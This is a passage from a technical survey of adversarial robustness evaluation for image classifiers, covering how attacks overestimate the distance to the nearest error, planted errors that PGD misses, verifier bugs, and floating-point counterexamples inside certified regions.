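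Longer runs made little difference to the pool's accuracy. Marro and Lombardi spent about three months tuning the attacks by hand for the results above. A second set of runs, with faster settings, took about eight hours on a desktop computer, and the pool's distances were 4.7% too large on MNIST and 2.0% too large on CIFAR-10. Brendel-Bethge's CIFAR-10 error fell from 509% to 51% with the faster settings, perhaps because its step size was a hundred times larger.

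Adversarial training increased the pool's error on all six architectures, and adversarially trained networks are the kind whose robustness people most want to measure. The largest rise, from 4.5% to 8.8%, was on an MNIST network with one convolutional layer. The larger error makes adversarial training look slightly more effective than it is. On the MNIST network, the ratio of the mean distances found with and without adversarial training is about 4% larger than the ratio of the exact mean distances.

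The attack software can add further error to the distance estimate. Siedel and colleagues tested the attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a popular Python library, and found many of them unsuitable for estimating distances. All its versions of PGD used the full radius instead of stopping when the label changed, and its version of DeepFool did not return tight distances. Marro and Lombardi had to modify five of their seven attacks to return the closest misclassified input found.

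### What an R² above 0.99 means

R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line function of another accounts for. An R² of 0.99 between found and exact distances means that inputs with larger found distances usually have larger exact distances.

An attack can have a high R² even when the distances it finds are far from the exact ones. An attack that always returned exactly twice r\* would have an R² of 1. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise had an R² of 0.91, although its distances were about 13 times too large. Random changes have to be much larger than the smallest change that causes an error, but the size needed still increases with the distance to the nearest error.

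R² can also be high when an attack makes large errors on a few inputs. Suppose the exact distances are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and an attack finds the exact distance on 99% of inputs. On the other 1%, chosen at random, it overshoots by 0.029. The exact distances have a variance of 0.1²/12, or about 0.00083, and the errors have a variance of about 0.0000083, a hundredth as much, so R² is about 0.99. But for an input with r\* = 0.02, the attack might return 0.049, almost two and a half times the exact distance.

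Marro and Lombardi suggest that a predictable error may be good enough in practice, because one could correct for it. But fitting the correction requires exact distances, and the pool's error ranged from 0.3% to 8.8% across networks.

### When established attacks overshoot much more

Croce and colleagues found far larger errors with their search through linear regions, which can attack networks too large for an exact solver. They compared it with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool under l2, on the first 500 test images of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The table shows, for an MNIST network trained against l∞ attacks, the percentage of images that the network classified correctly and for which the attack found no misclassified input within the radius. PGD used 10,000 random starts at each radius, and Carlini-Wagner used 100,000 iterations.

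| l2 radius | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 24.8% | 53.8% | 90.4% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 6.4% | 46.8% | 84.8% | 0.0% |

At a radius of 2.0, the network appeared robust on more than half the images under the best established attack, but it was actually robust on at most 3.2%. The table also puts a lower bound on the search gap. Carlini-Wagner's median distance was above 2.5, and the region search's was below 1.5. The median of r\* can't be larger than the region search's median, so Carlini-Wagner's median was at least 67% too large.

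UG100 has no comparable case because all its attacks use l∞. The network in the table was trained against l∞ changes but attacked under l2. Gradient-based attacks did especially badly on this combination, and also did badly on some networks trained to be certifiable under l∞. At a radius of 1.5, one of these networks kept 83.4% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner, 60.0% under PGD and 47.8% under the region search.

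On CIFAR-10, the attacks gave mostly similar results. For each of the three main networks, Carlini-Wagner came within 1.8 percentage points of the lowest result, and the region search came within 1.4. Croce and colleagues point out that these networks were less robust, so even a weak attack could find a nearby misclassified input. The agreement doesn't prove that the distances the attacks found are near r\*, because there were no exact distances to compare them with.

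On MNIST, extra computation helped PGD more than Carlini-Wagner. Increasing PGD's starts from one to 10,000 cut its average excess over the lowest robust accuracy from 23.7 to 10.1 percentage points, while increasing Carlini-Wagner's iterations from 10,000 to 100,000 cut its excess only from 17.0 to 16.8. The region search had an average excess of 0.5 points, but it was slow. For one CIFAR-10 network, it took 150 hours to attack 500 images, compared with 55 hours for Carlini-Wagner and less than a minute for DeepFool. PGD took 18 hours at each radius.

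### Comparing attacks with the best of a pool

When exact distances are unknown, researchers compare attacks with one another. In their 2026 benchmark on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues record the distance from each image to the closest adversarial example that any attack in a pool finds. They use these distances to plot the share of images that remain robust as the radius grows, and they call this curve the attack frontier. An attack's score measures how close its curve is to the frontier, with 1 for a perfect match.

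A score of 1 doesn't mean that the attack found r\*. On the one-neuron network, a pool of attacks that all start at 0 and follow the gradient would return a distance of 1 every time. Each would match the frontier, although the nearest error is at 0.6.

Croce and colleagues cite an earlier test that ran 11 attacks on the MNIST network in the last table and kept the best result for each image. At a radius of 1.5, this pool lowered robust accuracy to about 35%, compared with 74.8% for PGD and 25.8% for the region search. A frontier defined by those 11 attacks would still have been about nine percentage points too high.

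Maleki and Adibi use a single attack, PGD, instead of a pool. They describe the exact worst-case error as intractable and use PGD's result in its place. Some inputs in their experiments had no certificate, and PGD found no adversarial example for them, so the two methods could not show whether those inputs were robust.

### How far certificates fall short

On small MNIST networks, certificates were much less accurate than attacks. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance to a chosen wrong label for 100 test images and compared it with the radii from several incomplete verifiers, including the linear bounds of Weng and colleagues. Under l∞, the best certified radius averaged less than half the exact distance. The gap was also significant under the other norms and grew with network depth.

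Combining this with the Carlini-Wagner result roughly shows where the uncertainty comes from, although the two studies used different networks. If r\* were 0.1, the attack would typically return about 0.113 and the best certificate would be below 0.05. The gap between the certificate and r\* would make up about four-fifths of the distance between the two bounds.

These networks were not trained to be easy to certify. Training for a particular verifier makes the gap smaller, at least at small radii. For a small convolutional MNIST network trained with linear-program bounds, the exact error at a radius of 0.1 was 4.38%, and the best earlier certificate guaranteed at most 5.82%. The verifier failed to certify 1.4% of the test images even though the network was robust on them. This share rose to 13.5% for the same architecture trained and tested at 0.4. For an adversarially trained network with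 400 neurons, it was 5.7% at a radius of 0.1.

These figures describe the incomplete verifiers of 2017 and 2018. Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN can certify larger radii on the same network.

### Searches the solver did not finish

Attacks may do worst on inputs for which the solver could not finish its search. In Carlini and colleagues' l∞ test of the ordinary network, the attack's mean distance, inferred from the averages, was about 0.078 for the 52 unfinished searches, nearly twice the mean for the finished ones. Reluplex had shortened the distances in the unfinished searches by only about 2% when it stopped.

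The 6.0% average reduction over all 90 searches is therefore a minimum. If the true reduction in the unfinished searches was the same as in the finished ones, the overall average is 11.6%. If it was twice as large, the average is about 18%.

The unfinished inputs, which were omitted, could have larger or smaller relative errors than the finished ones. Errors might be larger because the neurons that can switch state within the ball slow the solver down, and each switch also changes the slope of the margin, which gives a gradient search more chances to move in the wrong direction. But the six finished l1 searches had their largest relative errors at short distances, where solvers tend to finish.

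In UG100, the share of unsolved inputs averaged 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, but ranged from 0% to 44% across networks. This allows a partial check of whether the error is small only because hard inputs were omitted. Marro and Lombardi obtained exact distances for every input on all three versions of their smallest CIFAR-10 architecture, and there the pool overestimated the distance by 2.1%, 2.4% and 3.1%. These figures are close to the CIFAR-10 average of 2.2%, so omission does not explain the small error on these networks.

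That does not settle the matter for the other networks. On the one with 44% of its inputs unsolved, the pool overestimated the distance to the nearest misclassified input by 1.4% on the solved inputs. If it overestimated the distance by 20% on the unsolved inputs, the overall error would be roughly 9.5%.

The choice of networks introduces a similar bias. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures and training settings that struck a balance between accuracy and the solver's ability to finish. Five of the six architectures have only one hidden layer, and the CIFAR-10 networks classified 32% to 56% of unaltered images correctly. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the common 8/255.

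These results are also hard to extrapolate to larger networks. On MNIST, the pool's error was smallest on the architecture with 100 hidden neurons and generally larger on those with 256 and 288. On CIFAR-10, the architecture with the most neurons, 1,800, had both the smallest and the largest error of the nine networks, depending on how it was trained.

### Checking larger networks and other models

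Researchers can check an attack on a larger network without finding r\* exactly. If the attack finds a misclassified input at distance d, a complete verifier can check the ball of radius d/1.1 around the original input. If the verifier proves that the ball contains no misclassified input, d is less than 10% larger than r\*, and if it finds one, d is at least 10% larger. This takes one query per input instead of a full bisection, although timeouts would still leave some inputs without a result.

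The exact distance is easy to compute for some other kinds of model. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives each input the label of the closest training example. Under l2, the inputs closest to one training example form a region with flat walls, and finding the point in that region nearest to x is a convex problem. Solving this problem for every training example whose label differs from x's and taking the shortest distance gives r\*, so no input has to be left out.

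For example, let x be at (0, 0), with training examples that share its label at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and examples with a different label at (1.6, 0) and (0, 2). The nearest example with a different label is (1.6, 0), but its region begins at (1.3, 0), halfway between it and the example at (1, 0). The region around (0, 2) begins at (0, 1), so r\* = 1. An attack that starts at (1.6, 0) and bisects the line back to x returns a distance of 1.3, which is 30% too far.

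For a single decision tree, r\* is also easy to compute. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, and r\* is the distance to the nearest box with a wrong label. An ensemble of trees is harder because its output depends on which boxes overlap, and the number of overlaps can grow rapidly with the number of trees. Neither model has a useful gradient, so researchers can use them to test attacks that need only labels, such as the Boundary Attack, but not PGD or Carlini-Wagner.

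## Why search misses adversarial examples close to the edge of the ball

An attack that overshoots the nearest error can still correctly determine whether a ball of fixed radius contains one. Suppose the ball has radius ε = 0.1 and the attack always finds an error 10% farther away than the nearest one. If the nearest error is at distance r\* = 0.05, the attack finds one at 0.055, which shows that the ball contains an error. If r\* = 0.095, the attack finds one at 0.1045, just outside the ball, and the test wrongly counts the input as robust. This attack gives the wrong result only when r\* is between about 0.91ε and ε.

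PGD never leaves the ball, so it can't make this particular mistake. Its misses near the edge depend on where it starts.

### Basins of attraction

PGD reduces the margin step by step until it reaches a local minimum or the edge of the ball. The starting points that lead it to an error form that error's basin of attraction. Tjeng and colleagues point out that PGD's chance of success from one random start is the share of the ball that lies in the basin of some error. If that share is p, n independent starts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

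The one-neuron network has its highest margin at −0.4. With ε = 0.65, the ball runs from −0.65 to 0.65, and the misclassified inputs inside it run from −0.65 to −0.6. If PGD takes small steps, it moves left from any start to the left of −0.4 and reaches these inputs. From any start to the right of −0.4, it moves right and stops at 0.65, where the margin is still 0.35. The successful starts span a length of 0.25 in a ball of length 1.3, so a uniformly random start succeeds 19% of the time. Ten such starts all fail 12% of the time.

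| Radius ε | Share of the ball misclassified | Share of starts that succeed | Chance that ten starts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% (a single point) | 17% | 16% |
| 0.65 | 4% | 19% | 12% |
| 0.80 | 12.5% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 18% | 29% | 3% |
| 1.00 | 20% | 100% | 0% |

At ε = 1 the error at 1 enters the ball, so starts on the right succeed too.

As ε falls towards r\* = 0.6, the misclassified share of the ball falls to zero, but the basin still covers a sixth of the ball. The basin's size depends on the shape of the margin. If the drop on the left began at −0.55 instead of −0.4 and still reached zero at −0.6, only 8% of starts would succeed at ε = 0.65, and ten starts would all fail 45% of the time.

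With more inputs, the errors can fill a much smaller share of the ball. Suppose a model has ten input pixels, its margin is r\* minus the average change to a pixel, and r\* is 95% of ε. The errors then fill about one part in four trillion of the l∞ ball, so random sampling would almost never find one. PGD finds one from every starting point because its gradient steps raise every pixel, and the errors are in the corner where all ten pixels are at their maximum.

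Suppose a model has ten inputs, each with the one-neuron margin, and is wrong only when all ten margins are zero or negative. For PGD to find an error at ε = 0.65, every input has to start left of −0.4, which happens about once in 14 million starts. Errors can fill almost none of the ball and still be easy for PGD to find, but with small steps it usually misses them when the slopes in most of the ball lead elsewhere.

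### PGD's success as the nearest error approaches the edge

Tjeng and colleagues had exact distances from their mixed-integer solver, so they could check whether PGD succeeds less often as r\* grows. They used four MNIST networks with the same small convolutional architecture, trained with linear-program bounds for l∞ radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They grouped the vulnerable test images by r\* into bins 0.01 wide and recorded how often PGD found an error from one random start.

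PGD nearly always succeeded when r\* was small, but on all four networks its success rate fell sharply as r\* approached the radius. Each bin pools different images, so a 50% success rate could mean that every image in the bin has a basin covering half the ball, or that half the images have basins covering all of it. Running PGD from several starting points on each image would have distinguished these cases.

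Distance from the edge alone doesn't explain another result. At the same r\*, PGD did worse on the networks trained for larger radii. If only distance mattered, an error at 0.05 should be easier to find in a ball of radius 0.4 than in a ball of radius 0.1, because it is much farther from the edge. Training for a larger radius may leave errors with smaller basins, wherever they are.

The same paper gives error rates for these networks over the whole test set. To see how many errors PGD missed, we first have to subtract the images that the network misclassifies even when unchanged, because finding those takes no search.

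| Radius ε | Wrong unaltered | Wrong after PGD | Wrong by exact solver | Wrong only when changed | Of these, missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 2.49% | 0.27 points (11%) |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 6.45% | 1.14 points (18%) |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 14.39% | 3.09 points (21%) |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 22.85% | 9.76 points (43%) |

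At a radius of 0.4, for example, 22.85% of images (48.98 − 26.13) are classified correctly when unaltered but have an error in the ball. PGD found errors for 13.09% (39.22 − 26.13) and missed the other 9.76%, a miss rate of 43% (9.76/22.85). If the 26.13% of images that are misclassified even when unaltered were included, the miss rate would appear to be 20% (9.76/48.98).

Each row is a different network, so the rise from 11% to 43% reflects changes in both training and radius. Even at a radius of 0.1, PGD missed at least 28% on the 500-neuron network trained with semidefinite-program bounds. The true figure could be higher because the solver left some images undecided.

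These results also predate stronger attacks, and Tjeng and colleagues don't state how many steps or starts PGD used for the table. In later tests by Croce and colleagues, using 10,000 starts removed more than half of the gap between PGD's estimate of robust accuracy and the lowest known value. This suggests that a longer search would have found some of the missing errors.

The 2026 verification contest gives a more recent comparison. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples using only PGD. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 1,007 in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182. Some of the difference is unrelated to basins, because SuperSimple took part in 17 of the benchmarks and α,β-CROWN in 24.

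Tjeng and colleagues saw that someone could exploit the fall in PGD's success when r\* is close to ε. A network trained to have as many errors as possible with r\* in that range would appear robust when tested with PGD, even though it isn't.

### Planting errors that PGD can't find

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks much like this in *SoundnessBench*, but to test verifiers. When a verifier claims a proof and nobody can find a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the proof is correct or the verifier has a bug. If the testers plant a counterexample in the ball, they know that any claimed proof is wrong. The counterexample has to be hard to find, because many verifiers run an attack first and skip the proof stage if it succeeds.

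For each network, they drew 20 random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates, randomly gave each one of two labels, and made sure the balls around them didn't overlap. The l∞ radius was 0.2 or 0.5. In ten of the balls, they picked a random point to become the misclassified input. Every coordinate of that point differs from the original input by 98% to 100% of the radius, upwards or downwards, so the point is close to one of the ball's corners.

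Training then combined two losses that pull against each other:

- The first pushes the network to misclassify the planted point, but only until the wrong class leads by 0.01.
- The second is adversarial training on all 20 balls. PGD searches each ball for points the network handles badly, and the network learns to classify them correctly.

In ordinary adversarial training, correcting the network on the latest points that PGD found tended to make it misclassify earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on all the points from the last 300 rounds.

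The cap of 0.01 also helped hide the planted errors from PGD. On four versions of a small convolutional network, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten planted errors stayed hidden with the cap, compared with 0 to 1.2 with a standard cross-entropy loss, which keeps increasing the wrong class's lead. Confident errors are easier for PGD to find, probably because they lower the margin over a wider surrounding area.

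They trained 26 networks this way, with 260 planted errors. They then attacked every ball with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps each, or up to five million PGD steps per ball. Neither attack found any error in 206 of the 260 balls. If the basins in one of these balls covered as much as 0.3% of it, 1,000 random starts would all miss them only about 5% of the time, so the basins probably cover less than that.

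Ten network designs appear at both radii. Search missed 63 of their 100 planted errors at a radius of 0.2 and 94 of 100 at 0.5. Over half of the difference comes from the networks with average pooling, but the direction is the same as in Tjeng and colleagues' table.

### Thin errors near a corner

To see why the planted errors are so hard to find, Zhou and colleagues took two of the networks and used PGD to search from each planted error for the nearest point that the network classifies correctly. The average l∞ distance was 0.00026 in a convolutional network with a radius of 0.5, and 0.00073 in a small vision transformer with a radius of 0.2. The misclassified regions are therefore extremely thin in at least one direction. They could be even thinner, because PGD can overestimate this distance just as it overestimates the distance to an error. In the first network, a PGD step of 1% of the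 radius would be about 19 times as long as the measured distance, so the attack could step over the region.

A planted error is near a corner of the ball. With 25 coordinates, the points that are as close to that corner as the error is make up 0.01²⁵, or 10⁻⁵⁰, of the ball, so no random start will land there. But PGD under the l∞ norm moves every coordinate by the same amount and clips any coordinate that goes past the limit, so it often finishes exactly in a corner. With ten coordinates there are only 1,024 corners, and an attacker could test them all.

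Even testing the corner may miss the planted error. In the convolutional network, each coordinate of the error can differ from the corner's by up to 0.01. This is almost 40 times the distance from the error to the nearest correctly classified point, so the network may well classify the corner correctly even though it misclassifies a point just inside it.

Errors that lie exactly in corners seem to be easier to find. The contest that Kaulen and colleagues describe included 50 networks that encode solvable 3SAT formulas, with one input per variable. Only inputs of exactly 0 or 1 count as solutions, so every counterexample is a single point at a corner. Four of the seven tools found counterexamples for all 50 networks. Some may have used exact reasoning instead of an attack, so this is weak evidence about PGD.

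Dividing the ball into smaller boxes should also help a search, because an error's basin can fill a much larger share of its box than of the whole ball. In the one-neuron network at ε = 0.65, the basin covers 19% of the whole ball, 38% of the left half and 77% of the leftmost quarter. α,β-CROWN can split either the input region or the states of neurons. On Zhou and colleagues' two sigmoid networks, it found counterexamples in 4 of the 11 balls with hidden errors when it split the input region, and in none when it split neurons. On most of the other networks, neither method found a counterexample within the 100-second limit.

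### The verifier bugs that planted errors exposed

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the 206 balls, and three reported some of the balls as proven free of misclassified inputs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each did this for ten balls when they split neurons, all on networks with average pooling. Both tools compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which treated every pooling window as if it moved by its own width. When a window moved by a different amount, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers used the test cases to fix the bug.

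The 2023 version of Marabou, another complete verifier, wrongly reported 29 balls as verified, 19 of them on vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an external solver, but the cause remains unknown. The same version had reported every instance in a vision-transformer benchmark as verified at the 2023 contest, where no tool found a counterexample to any of them. PyRAT did not wrongly report any balls as verified.

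A verifier with a serious bug can still pass this test, because the benchmark catches a bug only when the verifier reports a proof. Zhou and colleagues deliberately damaged α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making them use a smaller ball and narrower bounds inside the network. Shrinking the ball by 3% is enough to leave out the planted error. Yet neither tool reported a false proof on the four networks tested until the researchers had shrunk both the ball and the bounds by at least 26%. With less damage, the tools presumably couldn't finish a proof for the rest of the ball in the time allowed.

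The α,β-CROWN team proposed a new version for the 2025 contest, with 50 questions that each have a planted counterexample. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 and claimed 12 proofs, while CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, found none and claimed 18.

The organisers penalised all 30 of those proofs when they allowed counterexamples a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. When they required a counterexample to break the stated property exactly, none overturned the proofs, and both tools earned points for them. The counterexamples are so close to the limit that rounding on different hardware can change the answer, so these proofs are less convincing evidence of a bug than the pooling error was. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list a version with two networks and 60 questions.

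If every ball in a benchmark contains a misclassified input, the benchmark can't show whether a verifier makes mistakes on balls that contain none. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) introduced test cases whose robustness is known in advance. These tests revealed several problems with numerical tolerances and an implementation bug in popular verifiers.

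### Other reasons a search fails

A small basin is one of several reasons for a failed search, and the remedies differ.

Some attacks start at the original input, so they fail whenever the slope there leads away from the nearest adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues examined the cases in which the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack most exceeded the exact minimum. For most of the wrong labels, gradient descent had initially moved away from the nearest adversarial example and ended at a more distant one. Taking random steps before the descent didn't help significantly, but after a small step towards the nearest adversarial example, descent converged to it.

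This can be reconciled with the basin account, in which more starts always help eventually, if the basin comes close to the original image but is narrow. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and in 784 dimensions a random step is almost at right angles to the direction of the nearest error. It typically moves only about 1/28 of its length towards or away from that error. Few random steps would therefore enter a narrow basin, while a step aimed at the error would enter it immediately. Carlini and colleagues tested small networks with an attack that penalises distance, so their result doesn't show that restarts are useless for PGD.

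In other cases there are errors nearby, but the way the model processes its input makes the gradient zero, random or misleading. This is called gradient masking. Suppose the one-neuron network first rounds its input to the nearest 0.1. The margin then changes only in steps, with zero slope on each step, so PGD never moves. At ε = 0.65 it succeeds only if it starts at an error, which now happens 8% of the time.

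An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, which brings the success rate back to 19%. The other 81% of starts still fail because the gradient at those points is accurate. The margin falls to the right, so the search moves in that direction.

Masking has misled many researchers about their own defences. Tjeng and colleagues cite 2018 work in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated several published defences by getting round what they called "obfuscated gradients". Carlini and colleagues give the number as seven, all accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One warning sign of masking is that PGD finds errors no more often than random sampling does, as happens with the network with rounding. Without rounding, PGD succeeds from 19% of starts at the same radius, although only 4% of the ball is misclassified.

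A poor loss can produce the same symptom in an ordinary network. For example, large scores can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. With three or more classes, cross-entropy can also send PGD in a different direction, because it depends on all the wrong classes together, while only one of them has to overtake the correct class to cause an error. Using the margin as the loss instead often solves both problems.

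Changing the loss that PGD uses probably wouldn't reveal many of the planted errors. Zhou and colleagues' networks have only two classes, so cross-entropy always falls when the margin rises. PGD therefore takes the same signed steps on either loss, unless the gradient rounds to zero.

### How common are hidden errors in ordinary networks?

The planted errors may reveal little about networks that people actually use, because Zhou and colleagues trained their networks on 20 random inputs with random labels and deliberately produced errors that PGD can't find. Producing such errors was also hard. When they kept only the latest points that PGD had found, as ordinary adversarial training does, no planted error stayed hidden in any of the five runs in each of four settings. Keeping points from the last ten rounds didn't work either.

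That experiment shows how hard it is to plant a hidden error, but it doesn't measure how often hidden errors arise by accident. PGD still missed many of the errors in Tjeng and colleagues' networks, where none had been planted, though that search may have been far weaker than 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps.

Adversarial training might also unintentionally raise the share of errors that PGD misses, since it removes the errors PGD finds during training and leaves the others. PGD missed 12% of the errors at a radius of 0.1 on Tjeng and colleagues' adversarially trained network with 400 neurons, for which the solver reached a definite result on every image. That is close to the 11% for the convolutional network trained with linear-program bounds, so there is no sign of a large effect at that radius.

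Two benchmarks in the 2025 contest come closer to measuring hidden errors in networks without planted ones. The first has 200 questions about the small vision transformers mentioned earlier, with a radius of 1/255. Its designers removed every image that was easy to verify or for which PGD found an error in 1,000 starts of 100 steps. If hidden errors were common, the verifiers should have found some among the remaining images, but no tool found any. α,β-CROWN proved that 125 of the 200 balls contained no error. It left the other 75 undecided, so those could still contain hidden errors.

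The second benchmark concerns networks that predict how to run a power grid, where an error is a prediction that breaks a physical or safety limit by too much. The designers adjusted the questions until a simple version of PGD no longer found counterexamples. α,β-CROWN still found counterexamples to 5 of the 69 questions. SobolBox, which samples the region and then improves the most promising points, found counterexamples to 3 without using PGD. This suggests that the designers' attack was weak and that these errors were not especially hard to find.

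On the evidence so far, ordinary networks often contain errors that a short PGD run misses. Errors that even a very long run misses seem much less common, at least at small radii. Nobody has established how common they are at larger radii, where Tjeng and colleagues found the most misses. Even if these errors are rare in ordinary networks, that offers little reassurance when a supplier has a reason to make a network look robust, because Zhou and colleagues have shown that a network can be trained to contain them.

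## Misclassified inputs inside a region reported as verified

A correct proof rules out even the errors that PGD misses. However, most verifiers prove a statement about a network that computes with real numbers, while deployed networks use floating-point numbers. These keep a fixed number of significant digits, about 7 in single precision and 16 in double precision, so the computer rounds the result of each operation to a number it can store.

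Rounding in the verifier can push the reported radius r_c above r\*. Rounding in the network can change the scores enough that the running program misclassifies an input that the real-valued network gets right. The proof is then still correct for the real-valued network, but the running program computes a slightly different function.

### A linear classifier with three-digit arithmetic

Suppose a classifier has two inputs and the margin g(x) = 1 − (x₁ + x₂). At the original input (0.9, 0) the margin is 0.1. As in DeepFool, the l2 distance to a flat boundary is the margin divided by the length of its gradient, so

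r\* = 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.07071

This formula gives the exact distance, so there is no certificate gap to absorb a rounding error.

Suppose the computer keeps only three significant digits. It stores √2 as 1.41 and rounds 0.1/1.41 to 0.0709, which is larger than r\*. The input (0.95, 0.0501) is at distance 0.07078, inside the reported ball, and its exact margin is −0.0001.

An exact verifier would report a radius of 0.0707, but the program can still fail inside that ball. The input (0.95, 0.0495) is at distance 0.07036 and has an exact margin of 0.0005, so the real-valued classifier labels it correctly. The program adds the two inputs to get 0.9995 and rounds the sum to 1.00, which makes the computed margin zero and counts as an error. Subtracting the inputs one at a time would avoid the error, since 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and 0.05 − 0.0495 = 0.0005. Whether the program misclassifies this input therefore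 depends on the order of operations, which a proof over real numbers does not account for.

### Searching among neighbouring floating-point numbers

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, designed an attack that looks for such errors at ordinary precision. The attacker knows the model and can ask for certificates. The attack has three steps:

1. **Find the direction that reaches the boundary soonest.** For a linear classifier, this is the direction of the weights. For a ReLU network, the attack removes the neurons that are off at the current point, which leaves the linear function that the network computes there. It then follows the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the current class's score.
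2. **Move in that direction up to the certified radius.** Neurons can switch on the way, so in a network the attack takes steps of about 10⁻⁵ and recalculates the direction after each one.
3. **Sample neighbouring perturbations.** For each coordinate, the attack randomly keeps the current value or replaces it with one of the two nearest floating-point numbers above or the two nearest below. It runs the model on the resulting inputs and looks for an error no farther away than the certified radius.

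In the three-digit example, moving 0.0709 along the direction (1, 1) changes each coordinate by 0.0501. After rounding, the attack reaches (0.95, 0.0501), which is already misclassified, so the sampling step is unnecessary.

For verifiers that only check a given radius, Jin and colleagues took small steps until the label changed, then ran the verifier on the ball whose radius was the distance to that misclassified input. The attack succeeded if the verifier reported the ball as verified.

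### Why PGD and Carlini-Wagner miss these errors

One attacked model was a linear support vector machine trained to tell two MNIST digits apart. With pixel values from 0 to 255, one image had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, and the attack found a misclassified image at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924. The two numbers differ in the 13th decimal place, by only one or two times the spacing between double-precision numbers of that size.

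A PGD step of 1% of this radius would be about 33 trillion times the difference. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops at a distance that depends on its penalty constant and step size, and an overshoot of even a billionth of the radius would put its result outside the ball.

Smaller steps alone would not solve the problem, because the gradient describes the real-valued function. Very close to the boundary, rounding errors determine the sign of the computed margin, and they don't follow the gradient. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed one pixel by up to 10⁻⁶ and saw the scores fluctuate irregularly, although no neuron switched on or off.

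Testing every candidate is also impossible, because a single coordinate has about 131,000 double-precision values between 10 and 10 + 2⁻³², and an MNIST image has 784 coordinates. Jin and colleagues sampled 5,000 neighbours per image. This was often sufficient because the search had already followed the direction to the boundary, where many neighbours round differently.

### How often the attack succeeded

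Jin and colleagues counted successes in two ways. Under the weak threat model, an attack succeeds if the distance to the misclassified input, computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, is at most the certified radius. That distance can be rounded down, so the input may lie just outside the ball. The strong threat model uses a guaranteed upper bound on the distance instead, so a success is definitely inside the reported ball.

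| Model | Certificate | Success, weak | Success, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, up to 100 inputs | Exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| 45 linear support vector machines, MNIST digit pairs | Exact formula | 0% to 23.2% | 0% to 0.16% |
| Network with 1 hidden neuron, two MNIST digits | β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons, ordinary training | Mixed-integer solver | 15.8% | not tested |
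| Network with 100 hidden neurons, weights kept positive | Mixed-integer solver | 60.8% | not tested |
| Smoothed network, two MNIST digits | Randomized smoothing | 0.05% to 21.1% | not tested |

For the random classifiers, the success rate levelled off near 50% because rounding raises the computed radius about as often as it lowers it. Most of the successes under the weak model disappear under the strong model, so many of them probably depend on rounding in the distance calculation.

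In the β-CROWN and mixed-integer tests, the researchers chose each radius so that the ball ended exactly at a known misclassified input, where a verifier is most likely to go wrong. The rates from these tests therefore don't show how often a certificate at a standard radius is false.

The smoothing results are even harder to attribute to rounding. The attack tried 1,000 neighbours per image, so a close vote had many chances to flip. The highest rate, 21.1%, came from votes with only 100 copies. The rate fell to 4.8% with 10,000 copies and the same amount of noise, which suggests that sampling error caused much of the higher rate. Jin and colleagues say they did not study this interaction.

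### Moving the image until the verifier is nearly wrong

Jia and Rinard kept the radius fixed and changed the image. They attacked MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier, on small networks trained with PGD.

They darkened a test image by multiplying its pixels by a constant. Using bisection, they found a constant at which MIPVerify still reported a proof, but reducing it by some amount less than 10⁻⁷ would make verification fail. At that brightness, the lowest margin in the ball is barely above zero. Next, they used the verifier to find an input whose margin was close to this minimum. Finally, they made up to 1,000 rounds of random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that input, keeping each change that lowered the margin the program computed.

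The experiments used 32 images from each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and five ways of computing the same convolution, two on CPUs and three on a GPU. The attack found a misclassified input inside a ball reported as verified in 82 of the 320 cases. It succeeded most often against the Winograd method, a fast way of computing convolutions that rounds less accurately, with 7 of the 32 MNIST images and 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images. Many attacks failed because the verifier ran out of time before the search got close enough to the boundary.

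An incomplete verifier fails to certify some robust inputs, and this gap gives some protection. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. This protection disappears if the attacker can also design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron whose highest possible input was exactly zero, so CROWN treated the neuron as always inactive. When the network ran, rounding error activated the neuron and changed the label.

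### Networks built to fool a verifier

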